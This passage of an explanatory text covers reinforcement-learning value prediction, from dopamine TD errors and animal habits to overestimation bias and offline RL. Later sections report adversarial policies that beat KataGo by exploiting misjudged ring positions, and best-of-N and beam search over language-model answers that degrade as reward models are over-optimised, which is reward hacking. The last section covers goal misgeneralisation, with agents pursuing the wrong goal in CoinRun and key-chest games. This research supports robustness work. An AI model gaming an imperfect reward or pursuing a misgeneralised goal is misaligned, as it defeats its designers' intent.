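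At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the burst came after the light instead, and the juice no longer caused one. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate just when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, even though no other signal marked the time.

The trained corridor gives the same pattern if the light stands for arriving at A. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so the value before it is about 0 and the TD error on arrival is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0 = 0.73. The error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for an expected reward and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for a missing one. Timing experiments also agreed. Juice that came half a second early or late brought the burst back, and activity dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late.

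Schultz and colleagues pointed out limits to the fit. To get the timing right, their model gives every moment after the light its own adjustable weight, but they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain keeps track of time in this way. The neurons also responded similarly to apple and juice, and hardly at all to unpleasant events such as a puff of air. The researchers noted that an animal with only this signal to learn from might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

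### The dispute over the TD reading

Recordings can match a formula even if the brain doesn't compute it, so Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the computation itself in mice. They started with the nucleus accumbens, an area that receives dopamine, where some cells (D1 neurons) become more active as expected reward rises. They used light to activate these cells in seven patterns, such as steady trains and ramps, and measured the dopamine that followed.

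Dopamine activity rose when the stimulation began and dipped when it ended, much as a TD error does when a prediction jumps up or down. During long, steady trains of stimulation, it settled below its baseline, and it settled lower when the stimulation was stronger. A circuit that responded only to changes would have returned to baseline. The TD error for a constant positive prediction V without reward, by contrast, is γV − V, which is below zero whenever γ is less than 1.

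In another experiment, Campbell and colleagues trained the mice to expect water after a smell, then silenced the nucleus accumbens with a drug. Dopamine neurons responded much more to the expected water and less to the smell, while their response to unexpected water stayed the same. This is what should happen if the drug removes the prediction from the formula.

These results are good evidence that the circuit can compute a TD error, but they don't show how much of ordinary learning depends on it. When stimulation of dopamine fibres replaced natural reward, the mice developed a response to the predictive smell and a dip when the stimulation didn't come, but both were about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. The discount factor is also uncertain. Campbell and colleagues estimated it at 0.53 per second, close to one earlier estimate, but another group had found about 0.9. A reward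 ten seconds away would keep 0.2% of its value with a factor of 0.53 and 35% with a factor of 0.9.

Other recent papers differ on what dopamine signals elsewhere in the brain. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, describe a dopamine signal for errors in predicting the animal's own action, regardless of reward. Such a signal could strengthen an action merely because the animal often repeats it. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) stays closer to the standard account. It models dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region linked to habits, as reward minus a prediction based only on the current stimulus, even though the animal has other information. Since these signals come from different regions or pathways, they could all exist in one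 brain, but they count against the idea that all dopamine carries a single TD error.

A separate argument is about whether brains store values at all. Some researchers prefer policy-gradient models, in which the animal adjusts its policy directly and never looks up the value of an action before choosing. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that these models still need value in order to learn. The standard formula for improving a policy is

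change in policy ∝ average of Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where the ∇ term is the direction of adjustment that makes action a more likely in state s. Q sets how far to go in that direction. The simplest such method, called REINFORCE, uses the actual return from one episode as a rough estimate of Q and then throws it away. Fox and Loewenstein add that the immediate reward can't stand in for the return, except in tasks where each choice is over in one step. Many laboratory tasks are of that kind, which may be why the difference is easy to miss.

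A learner needs to know the return, but a return that it adds up once and discards isn't a learned prediction. This difference matters when reward stops. In the corridor without its reward, every trip has a return of 0, so plain REINFORCE multiplies its adjustment by 0 and changes nothing. The agent shifts to the fallback only if it happens to try it and gets a reward. A learner with a critic compares the return of 0 with its prediction of 0.81 and immediately makes the trip less likely. A learner can learn from a missing reward only if it predicted one, so the dip in dopamine is hard to explain without some stored prediction.

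### Rats and food they no longer want

Psychologists test for stored and planned values by changing what a reward is worth while hiding the consequences from the animal. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual design. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets, with either moderate or extensive training. The experimenters then make half the rats dislike the pellets, by letting them eat their fill or by making them ill after eating them. The other half go through the same treatment with a different food. In the test, the rats can press the lever again but get no pellets, so pressing can't teach them the pellets' new worth.

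A rat that plans can work out that pressing the lever now leads to unpleasant pellets and press less, but a rat that relies on a stored value for pressing will carry on as before, because that value hasn't changed. In the classic result, rats press less after moderate training but press as much as before after extensive training, which psychologists call a habit.

Rats can quickly become insensitive to a drop in a reward's value. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), 13 rats worked for sugar solution or pellets in separate trials, each of which began when a lever slid into the cage. After one session, they pressed less for a food they had just eaten their fill of, but after six sessions they no longer did. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats that had learned to associate sugar pellets with illness pressed as much as healthy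 controls while no pellets came, but less than the controls once pressing delivered pellets again. This would be expected if the rats relied on stored values, which change only when the action leads to the outcome again.

But long training doesn't always produce a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after free access to it, though individual animals varied. The evidence that long training produces habits is weaker still in people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three experiments in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. After three days of extra training, participants cut back their pressing as much as people with less practice did.

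In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that a weak devaluation can also make deliberate actions look like habits in this test, because someone who still wants the reward has reason to keep working for it. It is well established that rats form habits, but the number of training sessions is a poor guide to when habits will appear. They appeared after six sessions in one procedure but not after 100 in another.

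### Pigeons that lose food by pecking

Pigeons begin to peck a small disc on the wall, called a key, if it lights up shortly before food arrives, although pecking does nothing to bring the food. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, recount the first experiment, by Brown and Jenkins, in which 68 of 70 birds pecked the key within 160 trials. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams lit the key for six seconds and then gave food only if the bird had not pecked it. Ten pigeons trained under this rule from the start all began to peck, and nine kept pecking. Other birds, which had first earned food by pecking, continued for over 1,000 trials after the rule changed.

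Slow learning can't easily explain why the pigeons keep pecking. A Q-learning agent would keep separate values for pecking and waiting, learn that pecking brings no reward, and stop pecking. But the light remains a good sign of food as long as the bird sometimes waits. For example, if the bird pecks on half of the trials, food still follows the light on the other half. The value seems to attach to the light, and pigeons tend to approach and peck things that predict food.

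The pigeons also responded to the consequences of pecking. In a later experiment by the Williamses, described in Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi's *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (2014), a second key lit up at the same time, and pecking it didn't cancel the food. The pigeons moved most of their pecks to this key, and when the experimenters swapped the keys' roles, the birds soon switched. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared trials with a red key, where a peck cancelled the food, and trials with a white key, where food came equally often whatever the bird did. They found that the birds were sensitive to the cancelling rule, though it didn't stop them from pecking.

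Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. In *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, Sanabria and colleagues (2006) put 12 pigeons under the cancelling rule for 17 to 27 sessions. Pecking fell to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute, and they describe it as virtually eliminated. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds in the two studies differed. Their computer model chooses actions by a weighted sum of two scores, one from planning and one from stored values attached to objects such as the light. Simulated birds with a weight of 0.9 on the stored values keep pecking and lose almost half of their 50 possible rewards per session, while those with a weight of 0.2 soon stop pecking.

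In the first group, each peck lowers the value of the light, but the value rises again whenever a bird waits and gets food. This makes the next peck more likely, so the pecking never dies out. The model shows that differences between birds could account for both results, but Lesaint and colleagues chose its settings by hand to fit them. The procedures also differed. In 1969 a peck turned the light off at once, whereas in 2006 the light stayed on for a fixed time.

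### A disgusting cue that became attractive

Stored values lag behind changes in the world, so an animal that adjusts to a change before experiencing it must be using something else. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found such a case in 12 rats. Whenever one metal lever slid into the cage with its own sound, a tube delivered water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting. A second lever was followed by sugar solution and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

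The experimenters then gave the rats injections that made their bodies act as if they were short of sodium, a state these animals had never been in. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They were as attracted to the sugar lever as before and still showed almost no interest in the third lever. The rats didn't taste the salt again until later that day, and they now showed signs of liking it.

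TD learning can't produce this from a stored value. The lever's value was negative and could rise only after a TD error, which would require the rat to taste the salt in its new state. In the corridor example, this would be like V(A) changing sign before the agent took a step. The rats must have remembered that the lever meant a salty taste, not just something bad, and judged that taste by what their bodies needed at the time. After the rats had free access to salt for several days, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the very salty water again.

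A successor representation could explain part of this. It would store the link from lever to salt separately from the reward for salt, so a new reward would change the lever's value at once. But it wouldn't explain where the new reward comes from, since the rats had never enjoyed salt this strong. Robinson and Berridge use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which adds log κ to the learned reward, where κ (kappa) stands for the animal's bodily state. At κ = 1 the reward stays the same, and a learned reward of −1 becomes positive once κ exceeds about 2.7. The formula describes the reversal but doesn't fully explain it. κ has to rise for salt in particular, because a general rise would also have increased the value of the sugar lever, unless that lever was already as attractive as it could be.

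Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the rats' earlier experience with the sugar lever may have helped them to treat a metal lever as attractive, but that experience did not make the third lever more attractive. The result also doesn't extend to every kind of behaviour. In some earlier studies, sodium-deprived rats did not perform actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue for salt explains the difference. If so, an animal's attraction to a cue can change at once even when its learned actions take longer to change.

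### Artificial agents whose reward changes

An artificial agent that is still learning can adjust to a changed reward more slowly than in the corridor example. Agents such as DQN train on a memory of past steps, which keeps the rewards recorded at the time. Suppose the corridor agent's memory holds its last 1,000 trips, and it trains on them until its predictions settle. V(A) will then be 0.81 times the share of remembered trips that ended in reward. It falls below 0.6 only when that share drops below 74%, which takes about 260 unrewarded trips. A designer who knows that the reward has changed can avoid this delay by clearing the memory or recalculating the stored rewards.

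In an actor-critic system, the actor has to change as well. Its preference for the corridor grew over many rewarded trips, and it weakens only through the critic's negative errors. If the critic learns much faster than the actor, the critic's prediction may reach 0 while the actor still prefers the corridor. After that, an unrewarded trip produces no error, and only a better result from the fallback can change the actor further.

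Freezing the weights at deployment removes even this slow correction, so an agent with V(A) = 0.81 will never switch to the fallback. Planning doesn't help if the agent's model of the reward is frozen too, because the model will still predict a reward after C. But a network that carries information from one trip to the next can learn during training to change its behaviour after a few failures, and it can still do this with frozen weights after deployment if its inputs show whether the reward came.

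A frozen agent and a rat with a habit both continue an action that no longer brings reward, but the rat is still learning during its brief test and will eventually press less if it gets no food. The reward a rat gets from food and salt depends on its body's needs, both during and after training, whereas most artificial agents get their reward from a training process that ends. To respond to a new need as the salt-deprived rats did, an artificial agent would have to predict the outcome itself, not only the reward, and its designers would have to give it a way to re-evaluate that outcome when it chooses.

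## Why do agents pursue states they overvalue?

An agent that chooses the action with the highest predicted value will often choose one whose prediction is too high. Suppose an agent can take ten actions in a state, each truly worth 0, and its estimate of each has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, because an action with an upward error is more likely to have the highest estimate. Researchers call this excess maximisation bias. Economists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overrated the prize.

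The excess is proportional to the size of the errors and grows slowly with the number of actions. With the same errors, it averages 0.56 for two actions and 2.51 for a hundred.

Bootstrapping passes the excess to earlier states. Q-learning's target contains the highest predicted value in the next state, so with γ = 0.9 an unrewarded step into the ten-action state gets a target of 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39, although its true value is 0. If the earlier state also has ten such actions, each with its own error, their highest estimate averages 1.39 + 1.54, or about 2.9. One state further back it averages about 4.2, and over a long chain it approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.9) = 15.4. This worst case requires errors that never shrink and actions that are all equally good.

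Overestimation can lead an agent to choose badly when it is larger for some options than for others. If the excess were the same everywhere, the agent would still rank its options correctly. Suppose one door leads to a room with ten levers, each truly worth 0, and another leads to a room with a single lever truly worth 1. With the same errors as before, the agent values the first room at 1.54 on average and the second at 1, so it usually picks the worse room.

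An agent that is still learning corrects the high predictions it acts on, as with the overrated square in the corridor. It pulls the lever with the highest estimate, gets no reward and lowers that estimate. It may then do the same with the lever whose estimate is next highest, at 1.00 on average. The levers it underrates stay underrated because it has no reason to pull them.

### Online training

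Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to trace failures of Q-learning to this bias. They assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. For n equally good actions, the average excess in the target is then

γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

They expected the excess to be near this limit in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and near 0 in games with only a few good moves.

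Even a small overestimate can mislead an agent on a long route. With γ = 0.98 and a reward of 1 at the end of a 60-step route, the values of the first two steps differ by only about 0.006, so an overestimate slightly larger than that can make a step away from the goal look better than a step towards it. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that with five actions, Q-learning should fail on such a route unless ε is below 0.00943. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Their best method of approximating Q failed completely at γ = 0.98, and one of the neural networks often overshot its targets by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

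Errors can cause overestimation whether or not they are random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered a state with m equally good actions whose value estimates have errors that add up to zero but are not all zero. At least one error must be positive, so the highest estimate is too high. They showed that it is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the average squared error. In one demonstration, they fitted curves to exact values at a few sampled states. The more flexible curves matched every sample but were further from the true values between samples, which made the overestimation worse.

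Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to choose an action and another to evaluate it. In 2010, van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed learning two value functions, Q₁ and Q₂, and training one of them on each step of experience. The target for Q₁ is

r + γQ₂(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q₁ in s′

In the ten-action example, Q₁ is still used to pick the action, and it overestimates that action's value by 1.54 on average. But Q₂'s errors are independent of Q₁'s, so its estimate for that action averages 0, the correct value.

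Using two estimators can also make the predictions too low. If Q₁ picks the wrong action, Q₂ gives a fair estimate of an inferior action, and the target falls short of the best action's value. More pessimistic methods, common in actor-critic training, take the smaller of the two estimates. These are the average results when all errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1:

| Actions in the state | True best value | Highest estimate | Double Q-learning | Smaller of the two |
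|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action worth 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Two actions worth 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Ten actions worth 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 0 | −0.05 |

Taking the smaller of two estimates almost exactly cancels the upward bias when there are ten equal actions, but it makes the estimate too low when there is little or no choice of action. An online learner may then avoid a good state and never correct the prediction.

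Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's predictions on Atari games with the discounted returns that its finished policies earned. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the overestimation became extreme, and scores fell as this happened. The two-state example showed that bootstrapping from off-policy data can inflate predictions even without a maximum. Here, though, the maximum seems to be the main cause, because Double DQN, their modified version, also bootstraps from off-policy data and was much more stable.

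Double DQN chooses the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network, the older copy that DQN already keeps. With DQN's original settings, this change raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. When each episode began at a point from a human expert's game, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%.

Scores did not improve in every game. Asterix rose from 70% to 180%, but Centipede fell from 63% to 21%. DQN already played Pong optimally, even though it slightly overestimated values.

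In Double DQN, the target network shares many errors with the current one, so some overestimation remains. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) instead trained two value functions, as in the original Double Q-learning, though they still share some layers. This method overestimated less than Double DQN and outperformed it on 47 of 57 Atari games.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

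Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent entirely on recorded experience, for example when trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. The agent therefore can't correct an overestimate of an action's value in the usual way, by trying the action and observing the reward.

Suppose the recordings from the five-square corridor contain only downward moves, and the network happens to estimate the value of moving up from s₂ at 1.8. No recorded step starts with that move, so no update directly corrects the estimate. It also makes the target for moving down from s₁ 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 instead of 0.81, and more passes through the data bring the agent closer to this wrong value. When deployed, the agent moves down from s₁ and back up from s₂ repeatedly, and never reaches the reward.

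Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error, meaning unrealistic values for combinations of state and action that the data don't contain. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using an off-policy actor-critic algorithm called DDPG. The offline agent learned from one of three datasets:

- everything that another DDPG agent experienced in a million steps with a lot of random variation in its actions
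- the experience of a second agent that trained at the same time on the same data but also chose the actions
- a million steps from an agent that had already learned the task

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. When trained on the expert's data, it soon began to choose actions it overrated and the expert would not have taken, and it failed to learn the task.

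The second dataset gives the clearest evidence. Both agents learned from identical data, so neither the amount nor the quality of the data can explain why the offline agent did worse in every trial. But the acting agent tried the actions it overrated and the results went into the data, whereas the offline agent had no way to test its own mistakes.

One remedy is to restrict the agent to actions similar to those in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning trains a network to propose such actions, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest Q. In the corridor, it would never propose going up from s₂. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a finite problem without randomness, the tabular version does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, from any state in the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) extended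 the comparison to Atari games, using data from a single policy for each game. The existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of batch-constrained Q-learning did best.

Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the predictions instead. For each recorded state, it adds a penalty to the training objective:

log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)

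The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so training reduces the penalty mainly by lowering the highest unrecorded values. In s₂, where the predictions are 1.8 for moving up and 0.9 for moving down, the penalty lowers the value of moving up and raises the value of moving down equally. The recorded reward pulls the value of moving down back towards 0.9. No recorded reward counteracts the penalty on moving up, so that value falls until the agent prefers to move down. This would happen even if moving up were better.

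*Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that offline algorithms usually lower uncertain values, keep the policy close to the data, or both, and that this caution makes them struggle wherever the recorded behaviour was poor.

Researchers disagree about whether the value function is still the weakest part of these systems. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance often depended more on how the policy was derived from the value function, and how well the policy handled new states in testing, than on the value function itself. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this finding, arguing that training an actor to maximise a critic's estimates amplifies the critic's errors. It proposes training the actor only to imitate the data. The critic then picks from the actor's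 suggestions at each decision. The drawback is that the agent can't choose a good action that is missing from the data.

*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls value generalisation a fundamental bottleneck for agents that must reach many different goals. In a maze task, standard networks assigned high values to too many states under several algorithms, while a different network design gave much more accurate values.

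These findings are compatible because a critic can be accurate on recorded actions and wrong elsewhere, and its errors matter more when the rest of the system searches harder for high values. Whether a researcher then blames the critic or the policy depends partly on which is easier to fix.

### Search at decision time

Planning with a fixed value function also leads agents to pursue states they overvalue, because a search compares many predicted values and picks the highest. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, gave trained Atari agents an exact copy of the game to look ahead in. The agents could see the true future states and rewards, and used their learned values only at the end points of the search. In many games they scored worse than without search, and sometimes no better than random play.

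These agents had learned accurate values mainly for states that their own policy led to, but the search also evaluated states that followed actions they rarely took. In one position in Breakout, the ball was falling to the left, and the agent's stored Q values were correctly higher for moving left. One step of lookahead gave moving right a higher value, because the agent had seldom seen the resulting state and overrated it. Across 200 episodes of Breakout, the average size of the TD error was 1.5 times as large for other actions as for the agent's usual choice. The search selected the usual choice in only 18% of states.

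A deeper search compares more end points, which increases the overestimate, but it also discounts their values more and relies more on real rewards. The drop in score was especially large with a single step of lookahead. Hallak and colleagues corrected for the bias by subtracting a penalty from every branch that didn't begin with the agent's usual action. The corrected search scored better the deeper it went, and in several games it more than doubled the original agent's score.

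### KataGo and the encircled groups

In a game, the opponent can also look for states that the agent overvalues. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and predicts the probability of winning, and a tree search uses both to choose a move. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches.

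Wang and colleagues trained an adversary in many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. The first successful adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this completely.

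The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, surrounded the ring and captured it. These are its results:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits (patched) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits (unpatched) | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits (unpatched) | 82% | 50 |
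| 10 million visits (unpatched) | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary that beat KataGo loses to human amateurs, so it wasn't winning by playing good Go. It was trained with about 14% as much computing power as KataGo.

KataGo's value estimates show why it played into the adversary's trap. For most of a typical lost game, it predicted a win with over 99% confidence. That confidence then dropped sharply, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring, when it was too late to save the group. The adversary's predictions were less confident and changed much more slowly.

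The errors in the ten-action example were random, but KataGo misjudges a whole class of positions in the same direction. Many end points of its search therefore contain the same mistake, and comparing more of them doesn't remove it. More search helps mainly when it reaches the capture itself, which fits the slow decline in the adversary's win rate. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

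KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after the adversary was trained further against the improved versions, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions. They also put one version through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. *Beyond the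 Board* (2024), an article by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds a result for the December 2023 network with more search.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
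| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

Each defence worked well against attacks the defender had trained on, but a newly trained attacker could find a variation that the defender misjudged. To a human, these variations look almost the same and are about equally easy to defend against. The defences did make attacks harder, and the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits hardly ever won at 4,096. Since the transformer had the same weakness, the convolutional design can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program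 that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn to judge such rings.

### When more search gives a language model worse answers

A program can also search among a language model's answers. Best-of-N sampling generates several drafts and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Beam search scores partial answers after each step and continues only the best ones. Both methods select the highest of several imperfect scores.

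Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on how many candidates are useful. They assume that one candidate is right and the others are wrong, that the right one is better by Δ, and that every score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The best wrong candidate then outscores the right one on average once the number of candidates exceeds about

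1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

This is between 2 and 3 candidates if Δ = σ, about 8 if Δ = 2σ and about 91 if Δ = 3σ, so a slightly more accurate scorer can support a much wider search.

Researchers tested beam search with three models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. At width k, the search chose from up to k² candidates at each step. When it scored candidates by the probability the model assigned to the text, going from no search to a width of 4 lowered Llama's accuracy from 59.7% to 54.3% and Mistral's from 42.4% to 38.5%. Qwen's stayed about the same. With a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of an answer, all three models improved, by between 3.4 and 8.9 percentage points. The researchers tested no width above 4, so the results don't show at what width search with the process reward model would start to lower accuracy.

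The formula doesn't fully explain the falls in accuracy, because search does harm only if the errors favour bad answers in some way. If every score has the same amount of random error, the right candidate is still more likely to come top than any single wrong one, so choosing by score can't be worse than choosing at random. Suppose instead that 90 of 100 drafts are ordinary answers worth 1, whose scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other ten are strange answers worth 0, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. The highest score averages about 3.5 among the ordinary answers and 4.6 among the strange ones, so the program will usually choose a strange answer. Hallak and colleagues found a similar difference in Atari, where predictions were less accurate for actions the agent rarely took.

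Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found evidence of this overvaluation in best-of-N sampling with a small Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512 answers. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

To correct for this, they penalised unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to GSM8K problems, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that the reward model's score might be unreliable. Subtracting a multiple of this error from the score raised accuracy with 512 answers to 81.1% on GSM8K and to 11.0% on the harder tasks. But on the harder tasks, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the answer with the smallest error gave 22.1%, so including the score lowered accuracy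 there even after the correction.

More search doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, as selection by an imperfect score gets stronger, true quality can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

A value function can also cause a search to discard good answers before they are finished. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested beam search guided by a model that predicts how likely a partial solution is to end in a correct answer. This is a value function with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They compared the search with generating the same number of complete solutions independently, and counted a problem as solved if any solution was correct.

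Search guided by a value function did better than independent sampling when each produced one solution per problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, independent sampling caught up at four solutions and was about 20 percentage points ahead at 32. On the hardest problems, its lead at 32 solutions was 24 points, and this grew to 33 points when training had included only easier problems. At least 77% of the search's failures happened because the value function ranked every workable partial solution too low to continue, even though the language model had produced at least one.

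This comparison favours independent sampling, because a user would still need a way to recognise the correct solution among the 32. It is most relevant when a reliable check exists, such as a proof checker or software tests. A program can then generate many complete solutions and use the check to choose among them, instead of discarding some early based on a learned prediction.

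## What do value networks come to predict in unfamiliar situations?

The errors in the previous section did harm because a maximisation step, a planner or an opponent found them. A value network, a neural network that computes a value function, can also go wrong without any such search when the agent enters a situation that training didn't cover. The network's prediction then depends on which features it learned to rely on, and the training rewards may not have determined which ones.

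Suppose every training level ends with a coin next to a wall, and reaching them gives a reward of 1. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 when the coin is in view and x₂ is 1 when the wall is. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict the reward perfectly. The TD error is then zero, so further training on such levels doesn't change the weights. In a new level with a coin but no wall, the prediction is w₁, which could be any number.

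The starting weights and the learning rule determine the final weights. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally and stops at 0.5 each. If the wall is more prominent, so that x₂ is 2, its weight grows twice as fast and training stops at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. The network then predicts 0.8 for a wall without a coin and 0.2 for a coin without a wall. Inductive bias is the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on one of several solutions that fit the data equally well.

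### A coin, some cheese and too many keys

The rewards can leave the policy as undetermined as the prediction. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave the first explicit demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep agents. They modified games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games that generate a new level for each episode. They trained the agents with PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm, usually for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

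In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right, past enemies and obstacles. Once the agent was trained, the researchers moved the coin to random places it could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Even at 2%, agents skipped the coin and reached the end about a third as often in tests as before, though they died or got stuck more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

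An agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them, so the share of coins it collects can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A third agent, which kept learning in the new levels without reward information, reached 65.42%. Its gain over the baseline was almost three times the standard agent's, but it still missed the coin in about a third of levels.

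Koch and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In a second maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow gem placed at random, and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent uses up a key for each chest it opens, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key led to a reward, and an accurate value function would have assigned a high value to picking one up. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner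 of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

These agents competently pursued the wrong goal, and Koch and colleagues tested a way to distinguish this from incompetence. They compared two explanations of a path through a grid, either that the agent was heading for some square or that it was following a fixed rule for reacting to the cell ahead. The method gave the first explanation a 99.99% probability for a policy that reliably headed to the goal's old location, and 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and wandered when it started elsewhere.

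### The critic and the actor disagree

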